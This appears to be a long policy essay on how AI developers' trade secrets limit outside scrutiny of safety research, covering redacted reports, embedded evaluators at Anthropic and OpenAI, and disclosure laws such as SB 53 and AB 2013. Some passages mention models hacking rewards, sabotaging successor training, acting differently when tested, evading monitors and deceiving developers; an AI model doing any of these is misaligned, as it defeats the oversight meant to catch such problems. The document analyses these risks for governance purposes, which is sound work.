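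DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion and incidents that killed 100 to 1,000 people. They also had to guess how widely the company would use the model internally, from a few research teams to much of its workforce of about 185,000. A reviewer who guesses wrong may spend weeks criticising an argument the developer never made.

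The reviewers recommend that anyone assessing a safety case receive the critical engineering documents behind it, including at least the work that identifies hazards, estimates risks and sets safety requirements. Assessors should also be told what the system is, where the company will use it, which decisions the safety case supports and how long it remains valid. The reviewers want developers to publish safety cases routinely, but their recommendations about supporting documents cover only what assessors should receive. A company could follow them by publishing the argument and showing the sensitive documents to assessors in confidence.

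Few of these documents would help anyone train a model like Gemini. A definition of severe harm has no obvious commercial value. A list of the teams using the model is more sensitive, because competitors could learn where DeepMind relies on AI, but that is a reason to show it privately. If DeepMind had at least said that it had analysed the hazards but would not publish the analysis, the reviewers could have asked to see it.

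### What redaction cannot preserve

A redacted report can still include its conclusion, much of its reasoning, and an honest account of its limits. METR could publish its estimate, explain how uncertain it was, and tell readers which conclusions depended on evidence they could not see. DeepMind's reviewers had to guess which conclusions did. Redaction removed more of METR's reasoning, including its argument for crediting AI with most of the acceleration and its analysis of what might slow research down, both of which Anthropic cut.

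However well a company redacts a document, outsiders cannot check a conclusion that depends on the missing evidence. METR may have made a mistake as simple as the one it found in Anthropic's survey, and its readers could not discover it. A second team that looked at the same records and interviewed the same fifteen people could conclude that AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, but only if Anthropic gave that team access to the evidence.

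## Showing the full research to a restricted group of reviewers

Developers who won't publish their evidence can still let a few outsiders check it if those outsiders promise to keep it secret. In the invented study of reward hacking, a reviewer could search the 40,000 tasks for leaked answers, read the grader's instructions and query the step-2,000 checkpoint. The reviewer could then tell the public whether the finding holds up without revealing any of that material to rivals.

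Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model in use. And a model may behave well in a test because it has noticed that it is being tested. Apollo therefore wants embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as an employee.

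### How a confidential review works

The developer first decides which reviewers to admit. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, accepted in November 2026. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is a reasonable way to guard against spies and careless reviewers, but it also lets a company turn away the critic who would ask the best questions. Listing the permitted grounds for rejection reduces this risk a little, because past criticism of OpenAI is not one of them.

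The reviewers sign a secrecy agreement. This answers the legal part of the objection, because the material remains a trade secret, but it means that well-informed people have to keep quiet. METR (2026) published parts of its confidentiality policy, which requires staff to rely only on public information when they comment on AI developers. Staff may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communication, they should avoid saying that no company has a model able to do a certain task, because a listener might guess that they have seen unreleased models. Even saying that METR does not have access to a model can help people work out, by elimination, which models it does have access to. An assessor who hears a politician make a false claim about what AI can do may therefore be unable to correct it.

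The next safeguard is to have reviewers read the files on the developer's premises and computers, so no copy has to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and a workspace, and OpenAI is doing the same for Transluce. Keeping the files there protects against hackers who would find a small non-profit easier to break into than a large company. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

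Reviewers who work on the developer's computers can still remember what they read, so they can take away an important training secret without a file if it fits in one sentence. The developer may also be able to see which records they opened and guess what they suspect. Reviewers also depend on the developer's search tools to show them everything, though Transluce has kept the right to use some of its own tools and tests.

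Rules on conflicts of interest have to address the risk that an assessor with ties to a rival might leak the research, and that one with ties to the developer might be too lenient. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. Apollo also refuses any fee that depends on the result, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

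A cooling-off period, during which a former assessor may not work for a rival or assess one, would reduce the harm from what people remember. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months, so a six-month wait would make most of this knowledge much less valuable. It would also reduce the number of experts available, who are already scarce. If thirty experts were qualified (an invented number) and each assignment lasted four months, all thirty could work at once without a waiting period, enough for five teams of six. If each had to wait six months before moving to a different developer, each would work four months in every ten, so only twelve would be available at a time, enough for two teams.

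Before publication, the developer reads the draft and marks what it wants removed. This protects it against honest mistakes, since an assessor may not realise that a passing remark about the reward would be useful to a competitor. But the developer's comments seldom concern only secrets. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had more than a thousand of the agents' logs. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), they changed their report's structure, emphasis, tone and clarity after OpenAI commented. They also said that they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions beyond the exclusions they identified. Scientists often revise papers after comments, and OpenAI's comments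 may have been fair, but readers can't judge that from the final text alone.

METR tried to limit this pressure in its report on four companies' models by sending the companies a near-final draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. It made only minor changes as a result. However, METR admitted that the companies had earlier removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It did not flag each removal because it judged, subjectively by its own account, that the removals did not affect its conclusions about risk.

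Assessors need somewhere to appeal when they think a company is calling something secret merely because it is embarrassing. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee is a better judge than the manager whose work is under review, but it still belongs to the organisation that wants the redaction. An outside arbitrator bound by the same secrecy rules could decide whether a passage would help a competitor, though this would mean one more person had read it.

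The last step is publication, when the public learns whether the company's claims of secrecy were honest. METR (2026) read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property and the fifth as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers could not have reached that conclusion themselves and would have had little reason to accept it from Anthropic.

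### What Amodei and Altman promised

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on each frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, and said Anthropic would do it whether or not others did. He also said that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

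*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments, in which it promised editorial independence but also mentioned the need to protect confidential information and intellectual property. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

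Evaluators quickly tried to define what these promises meant. More than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The letter called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose the terms of their access. It also said that no developer should own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. Each company was asked to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff.

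Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors start from a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and then report publicly. It borrows much of this approach from auditing in other dangerous industries and concentrates on scheming.

A developer could protect more of its trade secrets by making specific claims and showing assessors only the files needed to test them. Suppose a developer claims that its training does not reward cheating. An assessor would need to see the tasks, the grader and a good sample of the model's attempts, but not how many chips the company used or what it paid for data. The weakness is that a company might avoid making claims it could not defend. Assessors would therefore need the right to suggest claims of their own, or at least to tell the public which claims the developer declined to make.

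### The dispute over who controls the report

On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. One of them said that the developer's employees might observe the evaluators at work, and that evaluators embedded at one laboratory might be barred from working at another at the same time.

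*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It normally removed confidential details, and evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

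A company that can redact secret passages has already protected its secrets, so the power to approve the whole report mainly adds control over the conclusions. The exception is when the conclusion itself is the secret, as when an assessor finds that one unusual change to the reward prevents cheating. Even then, the company could ask for a vaguer sentence without having a veto over the rest of the report. Anthropic's reason for approving reports by newcomers is that they may misunderstand what they see. That is a good reason to correct a draft, but it has little to do with trade secrets, and the company could respond publicly to a mistaken report.

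Both companies were also seeking very high valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, so they had reason to fear a damaging finding as well as a leak. Their concern about secrets may still have been sincere. Another person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that the overlap between a company's secrets and the evidence about a model's risk can lead to arguments and redactions.

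Accounts of the story disagree about a contract that Reuters had seen. Stan writes that under the contract, laboratories let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital writes that certain contracts forbid disclosure unless the company agrees. Radar Digital's version is more plausible, because the terms that METR and Transluce published both let the developer remove non-public information. It would be strange for companies that negotiated so hard to keep that right to have given it up elsewhere.

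Having staff observe the assessors is harder to defend than redaction. An observer might stop someone from photographing a screen, but software on a company laptop can already prevent most such copying, and no observer can tell what a visitor is memorising. An engineer who thinks the safety tests were rushed is also unlikely to tell an assessor while a colleague takes notes. If a developer insists on observers, it should at least keep them out of interviews.

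### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic acted first. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) added that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Evaluators would see material the company considered too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and would share their evidence and reasoning with the public. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company would have no veto over METR's conclusions.

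On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability research company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. The team will ask whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can elicit them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice them. The table compares two of OpenAI's pilots with Anthropic's two arrangements.

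| Arrangement | Team and duration | Access | Pay | What the assessors may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | None, though OpenAI covers compute | Its own report, on released models only and after redactions, with an account of the limits |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Limited access across training, testing and internal use | Apollo normally asks for a market rate | Public reports, with an account of the limits |
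| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Similar to an employee's | None for its October assessment | Its own conclusions, after redactions, with an account of the limits |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Part of a planned five-year investment | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | Probably subject to Anthropic's approval at first, as with other new evaluators |

Anthropic is offering broader access than OpenAI. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, although it may well have met its weaker commitment under the White House accord. He is also glad that the pilot is happening at all, voluntarily and with good partners. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

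Reviewers with more access are not always freer to publish. METR had close to insider access at Anthropic, which still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research. Transluce will see much less, but it may be able to publish a larger share of its findings because it is studying behavioural tests.

The most restrictive rule in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers internal-only models. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but they can publish results only about released ones. OpenAI has some reason to want this, since a rival could learn from the results how good OpenAI's next model is. But an internal model may already be writing the company's code, so some of the worst problems could arise there. Anthropic let METR publish benchmark scores for unreleased models, which suggests that a general ban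 is unnecessary. OpenAI could protect the same secret by delaying publication until it releases the model or until a fixed number of months have passed.

Transluce will give the complete findings, including those on internal-only models, to the board's safety committee. The committee can then act on a serious problem, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This term deserves to be copied elsewhere because it lets readers know about evidence the assessors never saw. An ordinary note about redactions covers only material they saw and could not print. If OpenAI refused a request for the instructions given to a grader, for example, readers would know that Transluce's verdict on reward hacking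 rests on the model's behaviour alone.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If every assessor described its terms the same way, readers could see at once which developers gave the least access or kept the most control. This information would not help a competitor train a model.

Apollo also considers the right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency", essential to its agreement. OpenAI could stop Apollo from describing a training run but still let it say that this left one of its four questions unanswered. A company that forbade even that statement would be protecting its reputation rather than its know-how.

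### Whether the reviewers are independent enough

The strictest critics think these arrangements cannot work, however well the companies draft them. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would usually have to step aside. An embedded assessor also works by the company's permission, without the state power that backs a bank supervisor.

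METR's conduct is some evidence against the harshest version of this view. It published a less comfortable account of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research than Anthropic had given in August. It has also written candidly that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed its four-company exercise. For example, it offered participants a "silent exit", a way to drop out quietly. This may have persuaded cautious companies to take part, but it also gave any company with something to hide an easy way to leave.

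Funding raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and Accenture is unlikely to recover its investment unless developers keep inviting it to evaluate them. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may struggle to meet the open letter's condition about other business if many of those clients use Claude.

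METR and Transluce have refused payment, but this removes only part of the pressure, because an unpaid assessor still wants to be invited back. Apollo normally asks for a fair market rate, arguing that evaluators should earn a living from their work as they do in more established industries. It would be better than either approach to have all developers pay into a fund and someone else choose the assessors. This would also make the trade-secret objection easier to test. A company could still reject an assessor for a stated security reason, but it could not keep rejecting candidates until it found an agreeable one.

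Perhaps the most practical of Gyges's complaints is that there are too few reviewers. Six assessors at a company where AI agents run thousands of experiments will see a small fraction of the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If six experts designed a good test and the company had to run it on every new checkpoint, they could cover far more than they could by reading logs. The company would have to let them check that it had run the test properly.

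### A separate pool for each developer

The other precaution that Reuters described, a ban on working at two laboratories at once, would lead towards a separate pool of reviewers for each developer. It addresses leaks that can happen without any dishonesty. A reviewer who has seen one company solve a problem may reveal what they learned by asking a question at another. In the invented study, it would be natural to ask, "Have you tried removing the fix from the project's history?", but the question would give away part of the solution.

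Giving each developer a separate pool of reviewers considerably reduces the risk that reviewers will pass secrets between companies. A reviewer who has assessed only one developer has no other developer to pass its secrets to, at least while doing this job. A reviewer who has assessed two could pass secrets from either one to the other. If there were five leading developers, a reviewer who had assessed them all could pass secrets along twenty routes, from each company to any of the other four.

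Fewer people would also know each secret. In the earlier example of thirty hypothetical experts, each reader has a 1% chance of leaking over a year. If six experts serve each of the five developers, each developer faces about a 6% chance of a leak. If all thirty rotate through every company, the chance rises to about 26% for each.

But separate pools would make it harder to compare developers, which is one of the main reasons to have outside assessors. An employee can say whether a company followed its own policy, but only someone who has seen several companies can say that the policy is unusually lax, or that a rival's monitors cover twice as many of its internal agents. Separate pools may also apply different standards. If one pool reports that developer A's model cheats on 4% of tasks and another reports 8% for developer B's, B's model may be worse, or B's assessors may count borderline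 cases that A's don't.

The pools could settle this without exchanging secrets by each grading the same 1,000 transcripts from an open-weight model. If the first pool finds cheating in 50 of them and the second in 100, the second is about twice as strict, and the two developers' models may be equally prone to cheat. This correction assumes that each pool is as strict with its own developer as with the shared transcripts, so it would not detect assessors who had become too friendly with the developer hosting them.

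Finding enough reviewers is the harder problem. The open letter asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations. Two teams of six at each of five developers would require sixty people, twice as many as in the hypothetical pool. With only thirty, each company would have one team and no second opinion. A team that spent years with one company would also come to know its staff well and depend on it for work, which is what Gyges complains of.

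A better compromise is to let one organisation work with several developers but keep the staff working with each one separate. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any ban on serving two developers at once has not taken hold. It already keeps each developer's information from staff working on another's. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone knows which model is meant. Only the people evaluating a model can generate or read its answers, and each evaluation has its own private copy of METR's software. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

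Under this system, one METR team could spend four months at Anthropic while another worked at OpenAI. A senior colleague could compare the two teams' reports after each developer had removed its training methods. The colleague would learn how often each model cheated, how many agents each company monitored, and which safety commitments each company had missed, but not how either company builds its tasks. If two findings looked inconsistent, the colleague could ask each team to recheck its records.

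Developers may object that these internal barriers depend on the evaluator's discipline, which they cannot easily check. They could require regular security audits, which METR says it already has at least once a year. Law firms and accountants commonly serve rival companies with different teams, so a developer that still refused to admit anyone whose employer also served a competitor would be asking for more protection than companies usually get from those firms.

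Separate pools of reviewers make most sense for the small part of the record that would be valuable even to someone who saw it only briefly, such as the methods used in a model still in training. Behavioural tests of released models reveal too little to justify keeping reviewers apart.

### Confidential review at a conference

Academic conferences could use a similar arrangement for papers whose evidence is secret. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, reviewers normally judge a submission from the paper and whatever its authors attach. A confidential panel would let a company submit a study of its commercial model without revealing the training details publicly. A few panel members would inspect the experiment record on the company's computers, and the conference would publish the paper with a statement of what they had checked.

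In the invented study, the statement might confirm that the six copies were trained equally, that the team tried only four fixes, and that a hand check of 400 tasks found leaked answers in two, but readers still could not repeat the experiment.

Many academics would object that this gives companies a privilege. A university group that refused to share its code might have its paper rejected, while a company could keep its code secret and still get the prestige of publication. The conference could reduce the unfairness by labelling such papers and letting anyone with a good reason for secrecy use the panel, including a hospital with private patient data. It could also require authors to show that they had published everything they safely could, and to repeat the main experiment on a public model where possible.

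Finding reviewers would be difficult. The best-qualified people often work for competing developers, which rules them out, and most of the others review for conferences unpaid in their spare time, whereas inspecting a large experiment could take weeks. The company could pay a fee to the conference, which would choose and pay the reviewers so that none of them owed the job to the company. Companies would probably want to veto individual reviewers, and the conference should allow this only for a declared conflict of interest or security concern. Academics who served would also have to accept limits on what they could say or work on afterwards, so a young researcher planning to work on the same subject would be wise to decline.

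A conference panel would suit a finished study with one main claim, which a few people can check in two weeks. It would be much less useful for finding problems that nobody has written a paper about, because the company would still choose what to submit.

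## What disclosure laws let developers withhold

The outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI see only what the companies have agreed to show them. Legislators could compel disclosure, but the AI safety laws they have passed so far let developers withhold trade secrets. Those laws cover companies' risk-management frameworks, model reports and serious incidents, but not alignment research as such.

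### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control and, in a single incident, contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were.

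Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days of discovering them. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request.

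The act lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original text for five years. The act does not require it to show that text to anyone.

Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum penalty is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes. Hattingh (2025) pointed out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that similar bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan let the attorney general request the unredacted text, while California's did not. California's attorney general could presumably get it during a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect the redaction, and the best evidence would be in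 the redacted text.

Employees may be a better check, because some of them have read the missing text. Under SB 53, no contract can stop staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the attorney general that they reasonably believe the company has broken the act. Since the act permits only necessary redactions, an employee who knew that a supposed trade secret was an embarrassing test result could arguably report the redaction. The act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a redaction that made a warning read as a reassurance might break it, although the developer has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

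In the law's opening findings, the California Legislature says that public trust would benefit from access to information as companies study the effects of their own technology. The law still would not require a company to publish the hypothetical study of reward hacking. The company would have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk that relied on the study, but it could leave out the tasks, the grader and the failed runs without redacting anything.

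The definition of a critical safety incident comes closer, because it includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. However, it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible, since researchers might run fewer tests if they had to report every successful one as an emergency, but it leaves out a large part of alignment research, which often works by provoking bad behaviour under controlled conditions. The cheating that staff noticed in the invented study happened in ordinary training, so the exception would not cover it, but tampering with programming tests probably does not increase catastrophic risk enough to count.

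### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's RAISE Act is similar in purpose. In the version that Hattingh examined in September 2025, a developer had to publish its safety protocol and could redact trade secrets if it described and justified the redactions. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could request the unredacted protocol but did not have to, and the bill did not specify what they could do if they disagreed with a redaction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

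The Illinois and Michigan bills of that time would have added a yearly audit by an outside firm to check whether the developer had followed the redaction rules. Hattingh doubted that audits would settle difficult cases. The developer would choose the auditor, who would have many other things to check and might know little about trade secrets.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign the code send reports on their most capable models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They may remove sensitive commercial information from any summaries they publish. They do not have to justify each removal to the public, but this matters less than it would in California because the AI Office has the full reports.

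The European code also comes closer to covering alignment research. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that reports cover a model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and AI systems that do alignment research oversee and evaluate other models. But they note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what a developer must disclose about internal use. One company might say only that its model helps evaluate other models, while another might explain which safety decisions depend on that work.

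| Rule | What the public sees | What the authorities see | How they can challenge a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions explained | Summaries about internal use, and incident reports | The attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act, as of September 2025 | Safety protocols, with redactions explained | The original protocol, on request | No procedure stated |
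| EU Code of Practice | Summaries without sensitive commercial information | Full reports on the most capable models | The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report |

A federal liability bill proposed in 2025 was stricter about redaction. According to Hattingh, it would give developers some protection from lawsuits in return for a public disclosure, from which they could redact a trade secret only if it was "unrelated to the safety of the artificial intelligence product". That test would allow very few redactions in a complete alignment study, because most of what a rival would want also helps a reviewer judge the finding. A company with valuable methods could choose not to disclose them and give up the protection.

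### Whether the exemptions could backfire

Hattingh's article in Lawfare, a legal website, makes three main arguments against these exemptions. The first is that a company can hide important safety information without abusing the law. Suppose it invents an efficient safety test that any competitor could copy after learning the basic idea. It could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers would learn that the model had passed without knowing what the test measured.

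Companies can also redact information that may not qualify as a trade secret, since usually nobody checks a claim until it reaches court. Unless the law provides a way to test the claim earlier, the information stays hidden even if the claim is doubtful.

The argument that the laws could backfire is that exempting every trade secret now, even when the information concerns a catastrophic risk, may make it harder for states to demand more disclosure later. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and a company has a stronger claim against a disclosure law if it reasonably expected its information to stay secret, an expectation such exemptions may create.

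Hattingh proposes barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how a developer is managing it. Companies could still withhold such information for security reasons. He would also have companies send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side.

The strongest reply is that a law without an exemption may not survive in court. Hattingh himself made part of this argument four months later, when he wrote about xAI's lawsuit against California. He thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act were safer from such challenges, partly because they exempt trade secrets and partly because the public has a strong interest in preventing catastrophes. The public learns more from a modest law in force than from a strict one that a judge has suspended. Outsiders can also criticise a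 published framework and compare it with what the company does, even if some technical details are missing.

That is a good reason to keep some exemption, but it does not justify leaving redactions unchecked. A regulator could read the original in confidence without destroying the secret. However, Hattingh's proposed rule about redactions would apply only to what a company has written down, and a company that writes vaguely has nothing to redact. He argues that his proposal would not burden developers much, partly because they can choose what goes into a framework, but that freedom also means the proposal might achieve little. Anthropic, for example, kept much of the evidence for its February 2026 risk report private simply by summarising it.

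### The Monsanto case

The idea that forced disclosure takes a company's property comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about the safety data that Monsanto had to give the EPA before it could sell its pesticides. The idea rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use.

Monsanto had a claim only over data it submitted while federal law promised secrecy, because the outcome depended mainly on whether it could reasonably have expected the data to stay secret. When it submitted later data, it knowingly accepted the risk of publication in return for permission to sell. The Court set aside a lower court's order blocking part of the law, because Monsanto could seek compensation instead. Hattingh writes, incorrectly, that the Court struck that part down.

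This weakens the argument that today's exemptions will prevent legislators from requiring more disclosure later. A state can apply new rules to models that companies have not yet built, much as Congress could set new terms for later pesticide data. But Hattingh cites a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down a law that allowed a state to publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the court found that the company could expect it because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies withhold their ingredients. AI has no comparable tradition yet, but one could develop if exemptions stay in place for decades.

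The comparison with Monsanto fits best for the confidential summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The state has exempted these summaries from public-records requests, so publishing the ones it already has would put it in roughly the same position as the EPA with the data it had promised to protect. Developers would have a much weaker objection if the state announced in advance that future summaries would become public after two years.

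The comparison with Monsanto is weaker for most alignment research. American developers do not need to submit alignment studies to a regulator before they can sell a model, so they cannot cite a promise of secrecy or a permit. A rival pesticide maker could also use Monsanto's test data to support its own application without repeating expensive studies. An AI company needs no such approval, so it would gain much less from a rival's test results than from the training methods behind them. A developer therefore has a weaker property claim than Monsanto over its safety results, but a stronger one over its training methods.

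Monsanto also objected to the government publishing its data and using it to help competitors. A regulator that read an experiment record and kept it secret would do neither. The case therefore gives developers little reason to refuse confidential inspection if the regulator can protect what it reads.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now testing the property argument against a different California law. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the summary must address at least 12 topics. These include who owns the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer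 cleaned them. The law has no exemption for trade secrets.

The law is mainly a consumer measure, but training data also matters for safety. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), suggests that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done this if it publishes nothing about its data.

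xAI sued in December 2025 and published a short summary the next day that it said revealed no trade secrets. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argued that developers spend heavily on finding good data that their competitors are not using. Publishing details would give those competitors a "roadmap", while consumers care more about how well a model performs. This argument has some force. The name of one unusual source might take up only three words in a summary, but could tell a rival exactly what to buy.

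xAI makes two arguments that California is taking its property. The more ambitious is that forced publication is an outright seizure, as if the state had built a road across its land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won such a claim over a trade secret. He thinks xAI would have to show that the summary AB 2013 requires contained the secret itself, not just clues to it. For example, a company's method for dividing data between pretraining and post-training may be secret, but AB 2013 does not require the company to disclose it.

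xAI also claims that the law restricts its property so severely that the state should pay compensation. A court would weigh the economic damage, the purpose of the law, and what the company could reasonably have expected. xAI says it had no reason to expect such a rule. Hattingh replies that California has long required companies to disclose facts about products ranging from pesticides to cookware, and that nobody had a settled right to keep summaries of AI training data secret. He concedes that xAI has a better case on older models. A company can avoid a new rule by not offering its next model in California, but it cannot undo the release of a model from 2023.

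On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land reports that he accepted datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. The company had said that many developers' datasets overlap and that the differences matter, but not that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try to prove its claim with more specific evidence.

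xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law remained in force. This appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for xAI would not settle whether California has taken its property. In its final brief, the company argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

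Supporters of the law say it requires much less than xAI suggests. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label and says developers need not hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. That is weak evidence, because xAI argues that full compliance would require it to disclose more than it has so far. Its competitors' summaries are stronger evidence. OpenAI's lists only broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. If California accepts that level of detail, it is hard to see which of xAI's secrets would be at risk.

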